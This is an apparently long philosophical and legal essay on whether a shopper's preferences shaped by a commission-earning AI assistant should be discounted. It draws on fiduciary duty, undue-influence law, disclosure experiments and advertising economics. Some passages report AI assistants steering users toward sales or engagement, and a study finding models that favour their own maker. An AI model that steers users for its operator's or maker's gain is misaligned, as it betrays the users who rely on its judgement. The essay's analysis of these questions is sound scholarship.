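Some people will knowingly accept advice that a firm has paid to influence if the service is free. ChannelX's *43% of Consumers Accept Ad-Influenced AI Shopping Tools Over Paid Alternatives* reports a survey of 4,250 people in Britain, the United States, France and Germany by PSE Consulting, a payments consultancy. Of these, 43% would be happy with a free shopping assistant even if advertising influenced its recommendations, while 27% would rather pay for an impartial one. If Mara belongs to the first group, it seems she has already accepted both the means and the end, which makes Aylsworth's objection to profit much weaker.

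But putting up with an influence to get something else is different from wanting its effects. Samantha goes to the hypnotist because she wants him to change her desires. Someone who uses a free assistant puts up with the advertising, much as a patient puts up with nausea to get the benefit of a drug. The user may even try to resist the advertising by ignoring it. Her agreement weakens any complaint that the firm wronged her, but it does less to show that a taste she picks up from the advertising is her own.

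A user who agrees to promotion in general may still not accept a particular process after learning how it worked. The survey asked about recommendations, and a user who expects a biased recommendation can try to allow for it. A gradual change in her tastes is harder to foresee, and once it has happened she may no longer object to it. The people in the book experiment who saw labels had been warned in general terms, but the debriefing still changed some of their minds.

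Some people may accept the bargain and still plan to discount the advice. According to ChannelX, 40% of those surveyed said that advertising would reduce their trust in an assistant's recommendations. The figure was 48% in Britain, and it was higher among people over 55 than among people under 35. The article doesn't report how many of the 40% were also among the 43% who would accept the free assistant. Anyone in both groups could give less weight to a preference that came from the assistant's advice without going back on the bargain. This might be hard in practice, since more than half of the people who saw a warning and labels in the book experiment still chose a sponsored book.

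## What do conflict-of-interest and fiduciary rules imply?

Someone who knowingly accepts biased advice in return for a free service has to correct for the bias herself. In medicine, law and finance, rules put much of this responsibility on the adviser. A surgeon who owns shares in a hip implant maker may have to tell her hospital, or let a colleague choose the implant, even if nobody suspects her of choosing badly. If similar rules should cover the companies that make AI assistants, they may also affect how much weight to give preferences those companies helped to shape.

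### Rules about situations

In 1993 the political theorist Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). His definition is now common in medical ethics. The primary interest is what the professional's role commits her to, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is often money, and is usually legitimate in itself. Doctors have to earn a living, for example, but the fee shouldn't influence their judgement about whether a patient needs an operation. Most rules focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, though writers disagree about whether those should count too.

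The philosopher Michael Davis puts more weight on the adviser's role. On his account, a person has a conflict of interest if a relationship requires her to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and she has an interest that tends to interfere with that judgement. The shop assistant who hopes to sell Mara a laptop has such an interest, but few shoppers expect him to judge on their behalf, so he may have no conflict. An AI assistant that offers to find the best laptop for her invites her to rely on its judgement, so its operator is more likely to meet both conditions, even if it earns the same commission.

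Neither definition requires the interest to have biased anything, partly because outsiders can rarely check whether it did. In The Carlat Report's *Jerome P. Kassirer, M.D. on Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, Kassirer, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, recalls a piece in the journal that judged diet pills less risky than staying obese. The journal hadn't known that one of the piece's authors was a consultant to the company that made Redux, a diet pill. The Boston Globe ran an editorial called "Malpractice at a Medical Journal". Even in hindsight, it is hard to say whether the author would have reached the same conclusion without the consultancy.

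The adviser may not know that the advice is biased either. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* describes how a researcher with a financial interest may unwittingly bias which patients enter a trial, how she evaluates the data, and even how she reads an objective measurement. It warns that such bias can be a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct because the researcher doesn't notice it. Sincerity therefore doesn't protect against this bias, and the operator of an AI assistant may be in a similar position if it doesn't know how training has altered the system's advice.

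A rule about situations avoids these problems, because an inspector who finds the payment doesn't have to show what effect it had. However, the rule also catches advisers whose judgement is sound. This is tolerable when the rule decides who should make a choice, since another surgeon can usually pick the implant. But the rule doesn't establish that the first surgeon's implant was bad. Rule-makers also don't try to remove every conflict. A report on medicine from the National Academies warns that financial ties may unduly influence research, teaching and patient care, but also says that patients benefit when academic medicine works with industry.

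### When a developer might owe loyalty

Lange argues that the developers of assistants that people use over weeks or months have fiduciary obligations to their users, although no fiduciary duty currently binds conversational AI. His argument starts from three features. The developer has discretionary control over matters central to users' welfare, such as their attention, mental health and capacity to make decisions. Users are vulnerable because they can't inspect the training data or the tests, and changing their settings doesn't protect them from choices the developer makes for its own reasons. Users also come to rely on the developer as they share information, build up a history and adapt the assistant to their needs.

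These features aren't enough to make someone a fiduciary. An employer also has discretion over things that matter greatly to employees, but isn't their fiduciary. Lange thinks a fiduciary must also undertake to act in the other person's interest, and that person must reasonably rely on the undertaking. The undertaking can be implied. A firm that builds an assistant for advice or support designs it to seem attentive and to act for the user, and so invites her to rely on it. According to Lange, fiduciary law typically treats undertakings of this kind as binding even if the contract disclaims them.

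The strength of the undertaking depends on what the firm built the assistant for, how much personal information the firm invites users to share, and how long it expects them to use the assistant. A shop's chatbot that Mara uses once would probably not meet the threshold for fiduciary duties, but a general-purpose assistant that she has used for months, with her own standing instructions, would qualify on Lange's account. Once a relationship passes the threshold, the developer owes all four usual fiduciary duties (loyalty, care, good faith and candour), though these are stricter for a companion than for a productivity tool.

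The implied undertaking is the step a firm is most likely to contest. Businesses are often friendly to customers without promising to manage their affairs, as when a hotel remembers how a guest likes her coffee. Lange can reply that the guest doesn't tell the receptionist about her medical worries and career plans every evening. That reply is stronger for some assistants than for others, so his conclusion depends on how people use a product.

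Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1993 that fiduciary duties are only default contract terms, the ones the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained. If so, a clear agreement could presumably replace them, and many people say they would accept a free shopping assistant even if advertising influenced its recommendations. Lange doesn't try to settle where the duties come from, but he holds that they go beyond the terms the parties actually agreed to.

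### Eliminate, neutralise or stop

The duty of loyalty forbids a fiduciary to put her own or a third party's interests ahead of those of the person she serves, but it doesn't forbid profit. Lange distinguishes three kinds of measures a developer might use to improve an assistant. Feedback that tracks whether users benefit creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect proxy for benefit, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the ratings have failed to track benefit and doesn't correct the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. Engagement measures tied to retention or revenue do create a conflict of interest.

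A fiduciary with a conflict of interest must eliminate it if she can. If she can't, she must keep it from affecting her judgement. If she can do neither, she must stop the conflicted activity.

The operator could deal with the commission on Mara's laptop fairly easily by refusing commissions. A flat fee for every laptop would remove only part of the conflict, since the operator would still have a reason to discourage repairs. To neutralise the rest, the operator could adapt the measures Lange proposes for engagement. It could separate the staff responsible for revenue from those who design the advice, bring in independent reviewers, record the reasons for decisions that affect users, and hold identifiable people accountable for those decisions.

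Conflicts of interest over engagement are harder to neutralise. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice she gives, so her firm can change how it pays her without affecting her knowledge of pensions. If a developer trains an assistant to raise retention, retention is both the measure of the firm's interest and the target that shaped the assistant's answers. Separating the revenue team from the developers wouldn't undo the training's effects. Lange says that current methods struggle to disentangle the two, so his measures can neutralise the conflict only if engineering improves. If the conflict can't be neutralised, the activity must stop.

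He doesn't say what would have to stop. Most plausibly, it is training on retention and revenue rather than the whole assistant, since he accepts that developers may consider commercial factors. The demand also applies only where these metrics shape the system.

Lange's account of loyalty also contains a tension. He writes that a conflict of interest is itself a breach, whether or not it harms anyone, but elsewhere that loyalty allows commercial interest as long as it doesn't take priority over the user's. An operator that takes commissions but has shielded its assistant from them seems to breach the first standard and meet the second. The second fits better with his order of remedies, because neutralising a conflict would be pointless if its existence were already a wrong.

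### A wider duty for platforms

Lange's proposal is similar to, but narrower than, one that the legal scholar Jack Balkin made in 2016. Balkin argued that the law should treat digital service providers as "information fiduciaries" because, like doctors and lawyers, they hold sensitive information about people who depend on them and can't easily monitor what they do. On his view, they should not use that information against those people.

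In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the idea of treating platforms as fiduciaries. Lange groups the objections under three headings. First, a platform funded by targeted advertising has a structural conflict, because it earns money by doing what a duty of loyalty appears to forbid, and its directors also answer to shareholders. Second, the duty would be hard to enforce at scale, since judges who can examine how one trustee treated one family would struggle to do the same for a platform with a billion users. Third, the fiduciary label might pre-empt stronger measures, because a legislature that had imposed a duty of loyalty might feel less need to restrict platforms' business model or break them up.

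In reply, Lange limits his claim to extended relationships with assistants, excluding platforms in general. Where suing over each user's case would be impractical, he also asks for changes inside firms, such as separate teams and independent review. He means all this to supplement regulation and competition policy.

The reply deals best with enforcement, since an inspector can check how a company organises its teams without reading every conversation. It does less about structural conflict, because an assistant whose revenue depends on retention has much the same problem as a platform that depends on advertising. The instruction to stop the conflicted activity implies as much. As for the label, Lange himself warns that people may misread his argument as a substitute for stronger intervention, but the warning may not prevent this.

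### What the firms promise

A firm's published promise of loyalty is closer to an express undertaking than a friendly manner is. *Corporate Loyalty* collects several such statements. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids an assistant from ever steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and it counts concealing relevant facts and "selective emphasis" as steering. In Claude's constitution, published in 2026, Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to "privilege Anthropic's interests" when deciding how to help users.

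According to the study, Anthropic's wording is weaker and mostly concerned with politics. OpenAI's "must never" is certainly firmer than Anthropic's "we don't want". But Anthropic's sentence names the maker's interest, which is the one a fiduciary lawyer would ask about, while OpenAI's names the assistant's agenda. Neither sentence mentions a third party that pays for influence, such as a shop or a sponsor, though the duty of loyalty also covers third parties. If a shop runs the assistant and earns the commission, Mara needs a promise from the shop.

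These statements also predict behaviour poorly, at least for the one kind of loyalty the study tested. xAI stresses neutrality heavily in its descriptions of Grok, yet its models showed the most favouritism towards their maker. The study found no published statements by Google or Alibaba about manipulation or conflicts of interest in their models, which showed no clear favouritism. Seven companies are too few to suggest that promises increase favouritism. A promise can still give users grounds for complaint, but it may not be good evidence that the firm has kept it.

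### Disclosure

The easiest response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it, and candour, another of the four duties, requires at least that. Kassirer doubts that disclosure helps. He says in The Carlat Report that even if a reader knows an author has a financial conflict, "you don't know how to interpret it". Mara would have the same difficulty with a notice that the operator earns a commission, because she still wouldn't know how much the commission changes the advice.

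Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make the advice more biased. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. Each estimator saw the jar briefly from a distance and received advice from someone who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The second group exaggerated, and did so more when the estimators knew how the advisers were paid. Estimators who knew this discounted the advice too little and ended up worse off than those who didn't know. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning, or they may have tried to offset the discount they expected estimators to apply.

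Mara's invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the operator has to disclose its commission, fears losing sales and makes the assistant pushier. Among the 200 people in the earlier example, the assistant now recommends the laptop to 98 of those it suits, up from 95, and to 90 of the others, up from 70. Its recommendations are now right only about 52% of the time, down from 58%. If the disclosure lowers people's confidence in a recommendation from 80% to 75%, they overestimate it by slightly more than before, and 20 more of them have been recommended a laptop that doesn't suit them.

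Advisers in the jar experiment could not avoid the conflict of interest. When Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, a duty to disclose led more of them to avoid it. Disclosure may therefore do more good by changing which conflicts firms accept than by changing how customers reason. The operator of an AI assistant can also decide not to take commissions, and a visible notice might embarrass it into doing so.

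People also stop noticing warnings. Lange points out that users who learn at the start that an assistant tends to agree with them either forget this or assume the current conversation is an exception. Repeating the notice beside each recommendation might make it work for longer, though "Sponsored" labels had little effect in the experiment with books. Disclosure is more useful if Mara has a second adviser with no stake, because she then knows when to consult that adviser.

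### How courts discount an expressed wish

The law of undue influence comes closer to discounting a preference than the duty of loyalty does, because it can stop a sincere decision from taking effect. The House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001) remains a leading English authority (Hill, *Undue Influence*, 2025). It resolved eight appeals in which wives had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts and later said they had signed under their husbands' undue influence.

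Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, explained that judges look at "how the intention was produced", a phrase from an 1807 case. The law doesn't treat consent obtained by unacceptable means as an expression of free will. Those means may be open pressure, such as an unlawful threat, or the abuse of a relationship in which one person trusts another to look after her interests. The complainant doesn't have to show that the transaction was bad for her, though in practice such complaints seldom arise unless it was.

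The person who alleges undue influence normally has to prove it. But two facts together will usually shift the burden of producing evidence to the other side:

1. The complainant placed trust and confidence in the other person, or that person had gained ascendancy over her.
2. The ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily explain the transaction, so it calls for an explanation.

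A court can then infer undue influence unless the other side satisfactorily explains the transaction. The worse the transaction was for the vulnerable person, the stronger the explanation has to be. Lord Nicholls defended the second condition by pointing out that without it, the law would presume undue influence whenever a child gave a parent a birthday present.

In some relationships, including parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, the complainant needn't prove that they trusted the other party. The law presumes that influence existed, and the other party can't rebut this. It doesn't presume that anyone abused the influence, so the complainant must still show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Marriage isn't on the list, because a wife may well have reasons of affection or self-interest for supporting her husband's business. Not every exaggeration is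 improper either, and Lord Nicholls thought some hyperbole natural when a husband describes his firm's prospects.

Advice from an outsider can help to rebut the inference, but it isn't conclusive. A person may fully understand a large gift and still make it under someone's influence. Whether the advice had what Lord Nicholls called "an emancipating effect" depends on the facts. He also thought solicitors were badly placed to find out whether a husband had pressured his wife, and that many wives would resent the questions. He therefore required banks only to take reasonable steps to make sure the wife understood what she was risking.

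In these cases the husband persuaded his wife and the bank benefited, much as an AI assistant may persuade a buyer while a laptop maker gets the sale. Courts traditionally released the wife from her guarantee only if the bank knew of the husband's misconduct. In 1993 the House of Lords extended this, so that a bank could lose its security if it failed to take proper steps when a wife guaranteed her husband's debts. Lord Nicholls later stressed that such guarantees have special features, above all that the guarantor usually gets nothing in return. A laptop buyer does get something in return, so the extension is a weak basis for holding manufacturers responsible for an assistant's methods.

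### A presumption written into a statute

California has turned part of this reasoning into fixed rules for gifts made by will, trust or similar document. *Probate Code section 21380*, in the version in force since 2020, requires courts to presume fraud or undue influence if the gift goes to the person who drafted the document or to a fiduciary who transcribed it. The same applies to a "care custodian" of a dependent adult if the adult signed while receiving the care or within 90 days before or after it. The presumption extends to those people's close relatives, cohabitants and employees. Drafters and the people connected with them can't rebut it. Other recipients can rebut it with clear and convincing evidence, but must pay the costs of the case if they fail.

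The giver can avoid the presumption by seeing an independent lawyer. *Probate Code section 21384* requires the lawyer to counsel her without any heir or beneficiary present, try to determine whether the gift results from fraud or undue influence, and certify in writing that it does not. *Probate Code section 21370* defines an independent lawyer as one with no legal, business, financial, professional or personal relationship with the beneficiary. California asks the lawyer to make this judgement about gifts to carers and drafters, although Lord Nicholls, considering a wife's guarantee, thought solicitors were poorly equipped to make it.

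*Probate Code section 21382* exempts most gifts to the giver's cohabitant and to relatives within the fourth degree, which includes first cousins. It also exempts gifts to charities and, for estates above a certain size, gifts of $5,000 or less. The exemption for relatives and cohabitants doesn't cover a gift to a carer who married or moved in with the dependent adult while providing care, or within 90 days afterwards, if the gift was made less than six months after the marriage or move.

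California's rules for friends who provide care have changed. In Bernard v. Foley (2006), the Supreme Court of California held that, under an earlier statute, friends who cared for a dependent adult were care custodians even if they were unpaid. The state's Chief Justice agreed with the result but asked legislators to reconsider. He argued that a friend who gives long, unpaid care is less likely to be after an inheritance, and that relatives have more time to notice if something is wrong. In 2008 the California Law Revision Commission recommended limiting the presumption to paid carers. *Probate Code section 21362* now excludes unpaid helpers whose friendship with the dependent adult began at least 90 days before the care, at least six months before the death, and before any admission to a hospice.

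Payment can determine whether the presumption of undue influence applies, as the California Court of Appeal's *Robinson v. Gutierrez* (2023) shows. Elvira Gutierrez lived with Gwyneth Robinson for nearly three years and did her cleaning, laundry and driving in return for room and board. Robinson left her whole estate to Gutierrez and died ten days after signing the documents. The trial judge decided that room and board were not pay, so the presumption didn't apply, and found too little evidence of undue influence without it. The appeal court reversed because room and board did count as pay, without finding that Gutierrez had behaved badly.

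The statute uses payment as a sign of what kind of relationship the two people had, and so of how natural a large gift would be. It isn't a rule against financial interest, since an unpaid friend gains just as much from a bequest as a paid carer does, and Gutierrez's room and board didn't depend on what the will said. An operator's commission, by contrast, depends directly on what Mara chooses.

### Mara's four advisers

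These rules sort the advisers differently from the argument about unreliable advice.

| Adviser | Does Mara rely on the adviser to judge for her? | Does a stake favour this laptop? | Conflict of interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend who owns the laptop | Yes, informally | No | No |
| Product tester on a fixed fee | Yes | No | No |
| Shop assistant on commission | Usually not | Yes | Doubtful |
| AI assistant whose operator earns a commission | Often, especially after months of use | Yes, the operator's | Likely |

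A court probably wouldn't presume undue influence in any of these cases. People often buy good laptops at the normal price, so the purchase doesn't call for an explanation. The answer might be different if Mara, after two years of daily conversations, signed her savings over to the operator. But she can still apply the two conditions herself, with a much lower bar, because she only wants to know whether to hesitate.

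Her trust in the friend and the tester meets the first condition, but nothing about their advice calls for an explanation. The AI assistant's advice might call for one, because the laptop costs far more than she meant to spend, she had resolved to repair her old equipment, and she changed her mind during a conversation that earned the operator money. A battery test that she can check, or a day with a borrowed machine, would be a good explanation. If the price difference were $20, a weaker explanation would be enough.

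The presumption does not apply to the shop assistant because Mara never trusted him much, even though his advice may be exactly as unreliable as the AI assistant's. A customer who knows she is dealing with a salesman usually makes some allowance for that herself. Someone who has handed over her judgement doesn't, so others have more reason to step in, and the rule is there to protect her. When Mara herself decides how much to discount the advice, her trust in each adviser is irrelevant, and equally unreliable recommendations deserve the same discount.

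The Californian requirements also suggest what should count as a second opinion. A lawyer who drafted a will usually can't certify it, and the beneficiary has to leave the room. By the same standard, another assistant run by the same operator couldn't give Mara an independent opinion. The product tester could, if he has no ties to the operator or the maker.

### From a disloyal firm to a mistaken preference

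Suppose a trustee invests a family's money in a business that she personally profits from, and the business does well. Lange uses this case to show that a trustee can breach her duty of loyalty without causing harm, because the wrong lies in the basis for her decision. The family may be entitled to a new trustee and perhaps to her profits, but her disloyalty alone gives them no reason to sell a good investment.

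Arguing that Mara's preference should be discounted because the operator was disloyal has the same gap. Even if the operator owed her loyalty and broke that duty, it doesn't follow that the laptop is wrong for her. The argument also needs the premise that advice given under a conflict of interest is less reliable, or that Mara would reject a preference formed this way. Fiduciary rules supply neither premise. They apply in full even to a conflicted adviser whose advice has always been excellent.

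Under the doctrine of undue influence, judges can set aside a sincere decision without finding that it was a bad one, but a stake in the outcome isn't enough. They need evidence that someone abused an influence, or facts from which they can infer it. And a successful claim only undoes the transaction. A woman who recovers her property may give it to the same person again once she is free of the influence, and the law will then respect her wish.

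Mara can take from these rules a rebuttable presumption against relying on the preference. It applies when she trusted the adviser to judge for her, the adviser had a stake in her choice, and the resulting preference calls for an explanation. Her now wanting the laptop shouldn't settle the matter until something outside the operator's control supports it, but this doesn't mean that the preference is probably wrong. Lange's remark that conflicted judgement can't be relied upon, however accurate a particular decision may be, makes sense if he means that a client is entitled to look for other support.

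A presumption is most useful when evidence is missing. If Mara could see how often this assistant recommends expensive laptops to people they don't suit, she should use that figure instead of the presumption. The operator is best placed to produce it. Courts put the burden of explanation on whoever gained from the influence, and a similar rule of thumb seems fair here. An operator that publishes nothing about how its commissions affect its advice has given her no reason to drop the presumption.

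The presumption against her taste for brushed metal is harder to rebut in this way because, although a tester can measure a battery, no expert can certify that she ought to like a finish. The nearest equivalent to emancipating advice may be some time away from the assistant, looking at laptops it isn't paid to praise. If she still likes the metal after that, the presumption has been rebutted, though the operator may owe her an apology for its methods.

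## Are friends, advisers and teachers not interested parties too?

If Mara spends that time with her friends instead of the assistant, they will shape her taste, and they may have stakes of their own. The friend who owns the laptop has seemed disinterested because he earns nothing if she buys one, but he may want proof that he chose well, or a colleague with the same charger. A friend who suggests another drink may want company more than he wants Mara to have a good night. Parents want their children to share their values, and teachers want students who will follow their ideas.

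Most people learned to like coffee, opera or hiking from somebody who was glad to have them join in. If an influencer's stake is a reason to discount a preference, it seems to be a reason to discount nearly every preference. Discounting them all equally would achieve little, because their ranking would stay the same. Someone who discounts only the preferences that firms shaped has to explain why firms are different. Their desire for money is not enough of an explanation, since people also give bad advice out of love, vanity or devotion to a cause.

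### Galbraith, Hayek and the wants we learn

Economists argued about this long before AI assistants existed. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, attacked the idea that a rich country needs to produce ever more because people still want more. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's wants make more production urgent only if the wants themselves are urgent.
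2. Wants are not urgent if the production that satisfies them also created them.
3. As a society grows richer, production creates more of its wants. It does so passively, when people want what their neighbours have bought, and actively, through advertising.
4. So in a rich society, people's wants no longer show that more production is urgent.

Econlib points out that Galbraith wasn't complaining about frivolous tastes. He thought a society could have good reason to satisfy wants with bizarre or even immoral origins. In his example, we should help a man whose demons make him crave silk shirts. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might do better to have fewer of them.

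Galbraith also compared economists to a man who collects money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full. The comparison supports his point about production, since the town would do better to stop the doctor than to build another ward. But the people in the beds are still hurt, and they need treatment as much as anyone else. So even if a firm created Mara's want to satisfy it, and even if economists shouldn't count the sale as progress, her want could still deserve full weight.

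He also thought advertisers can persuade only people whose wants aren't pressing, because a hungry man doesn't need anyone to tell him he needs food. This is a poor test, because Mara's wrists may hurt every evening without her knowing that a different keyboard would help, and a patient may badly need a drug she has never heard of.

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, replied that this reasoning would make all human culture unimportant. He wrote that people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else from one another. Nobody wanted literature before somebody produced it. He thought it absurd to call his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope less important because it did not originate with him. He added that state schools try to give children a taste for literature and even employ writers to do it.

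Hayek is right that a want can come from other people and still be important. But the schoolteacher differs from the operator of Mara's assistant in ways he doesn't discuss. A teacher usually earns the same whichever novelist her pupils come to love. She also teaches them to read critically, so they can use what they learn to reject her own favourites. Suppose Trollope's publisher paid her for every pupil who asked for his novels at Christmas. The pupils' love of Trollope might be just as real, but their parents would want to know which other writers she had left out.

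### Could one assistant determine what people want?

Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could "deliberately determine what the consumers will want". He denied that any producer can, because each one's success in winning customers also depends on its rivals and many other influences. Together, the producers' uncoordinated efforts are only one part of the environment that shapes people's tastes. Hayek added that even if each consumer faced pressure from a single producer, the example of other people would soon offset the harm.

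Both safeguards are weaker if Mara consults one assistant about most of what she buys. Rival laptop makers still exist, but she may hear of them only through the assistant, so its operator controls how much she hears about them. The operator can also coordinate influences that Hayek assumed were uncoordinated. It could have the assistant praise expensive laptops, then expensive laptop bags, and then insurance for both.

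Other people's choices offer an independent view only if the same assistant didn't shape them. Suppose 6 of Mara's 20 colleagues would have bought the expensive laptop without advice, and the assistant they all use raises the number to 10. If Mara looks to them for an independent view, she sees the assistant's influence again. Hayek himself noted that people persuaded by a producer then influence others, and this could spread the producer's influence instead of offsetting it.

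Even so, nothing published suggests that an assistant can determine what people want. Many readers in the book experiment still chose a book without a sponsor after talking to the most persuasive chatbot. Mara can also use another firm's assistant or walk into a shop, so Hayek's denial probably still holds. But he was answering a sweeping claim about whole economies, and the case for discounting a preference needs a much weaker premise. A commission can weaken the assistant's advice as evidence even if Mara could have ignored that advice.

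### Old tastes or new ones

Suppose an advertising campaign gives people a liking for brushed metal, and they pay more for laptops made of it. They have wasted money by the standard of their old tastes, but may have gained by the standard of their new ones. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, argued that for some purposes there is no need to choose between the two standards. They concluded that the market produces too much of this kind of advertising even when judged by people's new tastes, and even if the advertiser's monopoly profits count as a benefit.

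An invented example shows how this can happen. A firm with no competitors sells 1,000 laptops at $1,000 each, and each costs $600 to make. To sell one more, it would have to cut the price by 40 cents. It spends $20,000 on a campaign that makes every buyer willing to pay $20 more. The firm now earns the most by raising the price to $1,010 and selling 1,025 laptops. Its income after production costs rises from $400,000 to $420,250, so it gains $250 after paying for the campaign.

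The first 1,000 buyers each pay $10 more for a laptop they would have bought anyway, which costs them $10,000 in total. The other 25 sales matter much less. Those buyers overpay if we judge by their old tastes, which value the laptops at $995 on average, and gain a little if we judge by their new tastes, which value them at $1,015.

| Tastes used to judge the campaign | Buyers | Firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
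| Old tastes throughout | −$10,375 | +$250 | −$10,125 |
| New tastes throughout | −$9,875 | +$250 | −$9,625 |
| Old tastes before, new tastes after | +$10,125 | +$250 | +$10,375 |

Dixit and Norman allow either of the first two standards, provided that the same one applies before and after the campaign. For a small campaign, both come close to

ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − Q₀ΔP

where ΔW is the change in total welfare, ΔΠ the change in the firm's profit, Q₀ the number of laptops it sold before the campaign and ΔP the rise in price. Here this gives $250 − $10,000, or −$9,750. The firm counts the $10,000 as income, but that money only moves from buyers to the firm. A firm that looks only at its own profit will therefore advertise more than is good for everyone taken together.

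The argument depends on advertising raising the price, and the evidence on whether it usually does is mixed. It also omits a gain shown in the last row of the table. After the campaign, each of the first 1,000 buyers values the laptop $20 more, which adds up to $20,000. This gain doesn't count under a fixed standard, which assigns those laptops the same value before and after the campaign.

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, offer another way to avoid the problem of changing tastes. They assume that people's underlying tastes stay the same and treat an advertisement and its product as complements, meaning that one can make the other more enjoyable, as milk does for coffee. The extra $20 can then count as a real benefit, and there may be too little or too much advertising.

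Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that Dixit and Norman's analysis fails when there is more than one consumer. Suppose a shop has one laptop, and Ann buys it because she values it slightly more than Ben does. A campaign then leaves Ann's tastes unchanged but makes Ben value the laptop $200 more than she does. If he now buys it instead, the change is a gain of $200, judged by tastes after the campaign. Dixit and Norman ignored such gains because they assumed that products already went to the people who would value them most after the campaign.

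So economists can't entirely avoid choosing between old and new tastes. Whether the extra $20,000 is a real benefit depends on whether the buyers' new liking for metal should count as much as their old indifference.

Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, draws a practical test from the theory of complements. An advertisement can make a pair of shoes better by making the wearer feel like a basketball star, or it can sell shoes by making people discontented with the ones they have. The test is whether people would pay for the advertising or would have to be paid or forced to put up with it. He concludes that people would rather avoid most advertising.

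People pay for piano lessons and seek out their friends, while many put up with advertisements only because the service is free. This is a reason to treat teachers and advertisers differently, whether or not money corrupts. But people also pay for flattery and gambling, so their willingness to pay is limited evidence that an influence is good for them.

### How commissions affect human advisers

It is usually hard to prove that a commission led someone to give bad advice, because the client may have had her own reasons for buying. Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, studied a market where that explanation fails, the market for reverse convertibles. These bonds pay a fixed rate of interest but may repay the investor in a company's shares if the share price falls far enough.

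On 30 June 2008, JPMorgan Chase issued two of these bonds at the same price. Both lasted a year and depended in the same way on Microsoft's share price, but one paid 11.25% interest and the other 9%. No investor had a reason to choose the second, but according to Egan's 2014 draft, investors bought more than ten times as much of it as of the first. JPMorgan paid brokers a commission of 3.09% on the worse bond and 2.15% on the better one. When a client put $10,000 into the worse bond, the broker earned $94 more and the client received $225 less in interest.

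Egan found more than 100 bonds that belonged to such mismatched pairs. When both versions were on sale, investors as a group bought 16% more of the worse one, even though the issuers had to disclose the commissions and the typical buyers were wealthy households. Choosing the better bond would have raised their risk-adjusted returns by 1.60% on average. American brokers had no fiduciary duty to their clients at the time.

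But the commission was only part of the problem. Egan thinks most investors who bought the worse bond didn't know about the better one, because searching takes time and they relied on the broker to do it. In the 2014 draft, he estimated that aligning brokers' incentives with their clients' would raise returns by 0.8 percentage points. In a later version, the estimate was 0.95 to 1.2 points, according to Alpha Architect (2020). These estimates are less certain than the sales figures because they come from a model of how people search.

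Estate agents and their clients both earn more if a house sells for more. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared homes that agents sold for clients with homes that agents sold for themselves. After adjusting for observable differences, the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Rutherford, Springer and Yavas (2005) found that agents got 3% to 7% more for their own flats.

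Agents' commissions may explain the difference. Suppose an agent personally keeps 1.5% of the sale price. If waiting longer would raise the price of a $300,000 house by 3.7%, the client would get about $11,100 more, but the agent would keep only about $167 of it. She may decide that this isn't worth another week of viewings and advise the client to accept the lower offer. When she owns the house, she keeps nearly all of the $11,100. The agents' homes may also have been better in ways the researchers couldn't see, but these incentives would produce the same pattern. An adviser can give advice that costs her client a lot of money even if she earns slightly more when the client does well.

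Advisers can also give bad advice that they sincerely believe. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared the personal investments of Canadian financial advisers with those of their clients. According to CXO Advisory, the sample in an earlier draft was 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients, from 1999 to 2013. The advisers traded often, bought investments that had recently risen, preferred expensive funds and didn't diversify enough, and their clients did much the same. After fees, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than investments with similar risks would have earned.

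The advisers held expensive funds themselves, and they went on investing in the same way after they left the industry and had no clients to convince. Most of them apparently believed the advice they gave and followed it themselves. A friend with the same beliefs would have done Mara as much harm, even without being paid.

This finding doesn't show that commissions are harmless, though. In an earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), the same researchers found that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. A firm that depends on commissions also has a reason to hire and keep people who sincerely believe in expensive funds. The firm's interest could then shape the advice even if no adviser thinks about money, much as a model with no interests of its own can follow an operator's instructions.

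The case of the Canadian advisers shows why a friend's advice can deserve a larger discount than a firm's. Suppose Mara's friend knows nothing about laptops and recommends the one he owns to everyone. She learns nothing from his recommendation about whether that laptop suits her. The assistant on commission would be a slightly better guide, because the assistant's advice in the earlier example carried some information.

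### Interests other than money

Medical researchers have a similar dispute over whether non-financial interests create conflicts of interest. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016), Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued that they do not. There is strong evidence that industry money systematically biases research. Beliefs, training and personal experience also influence researchers, but everyone has these, and nobody can give them up as they could a consultancy. Bero and Grundy thought that calling these influences conflicts of interest would confuse the rules, and preferred to deal with them in other ways, such as including people with different perspectives.

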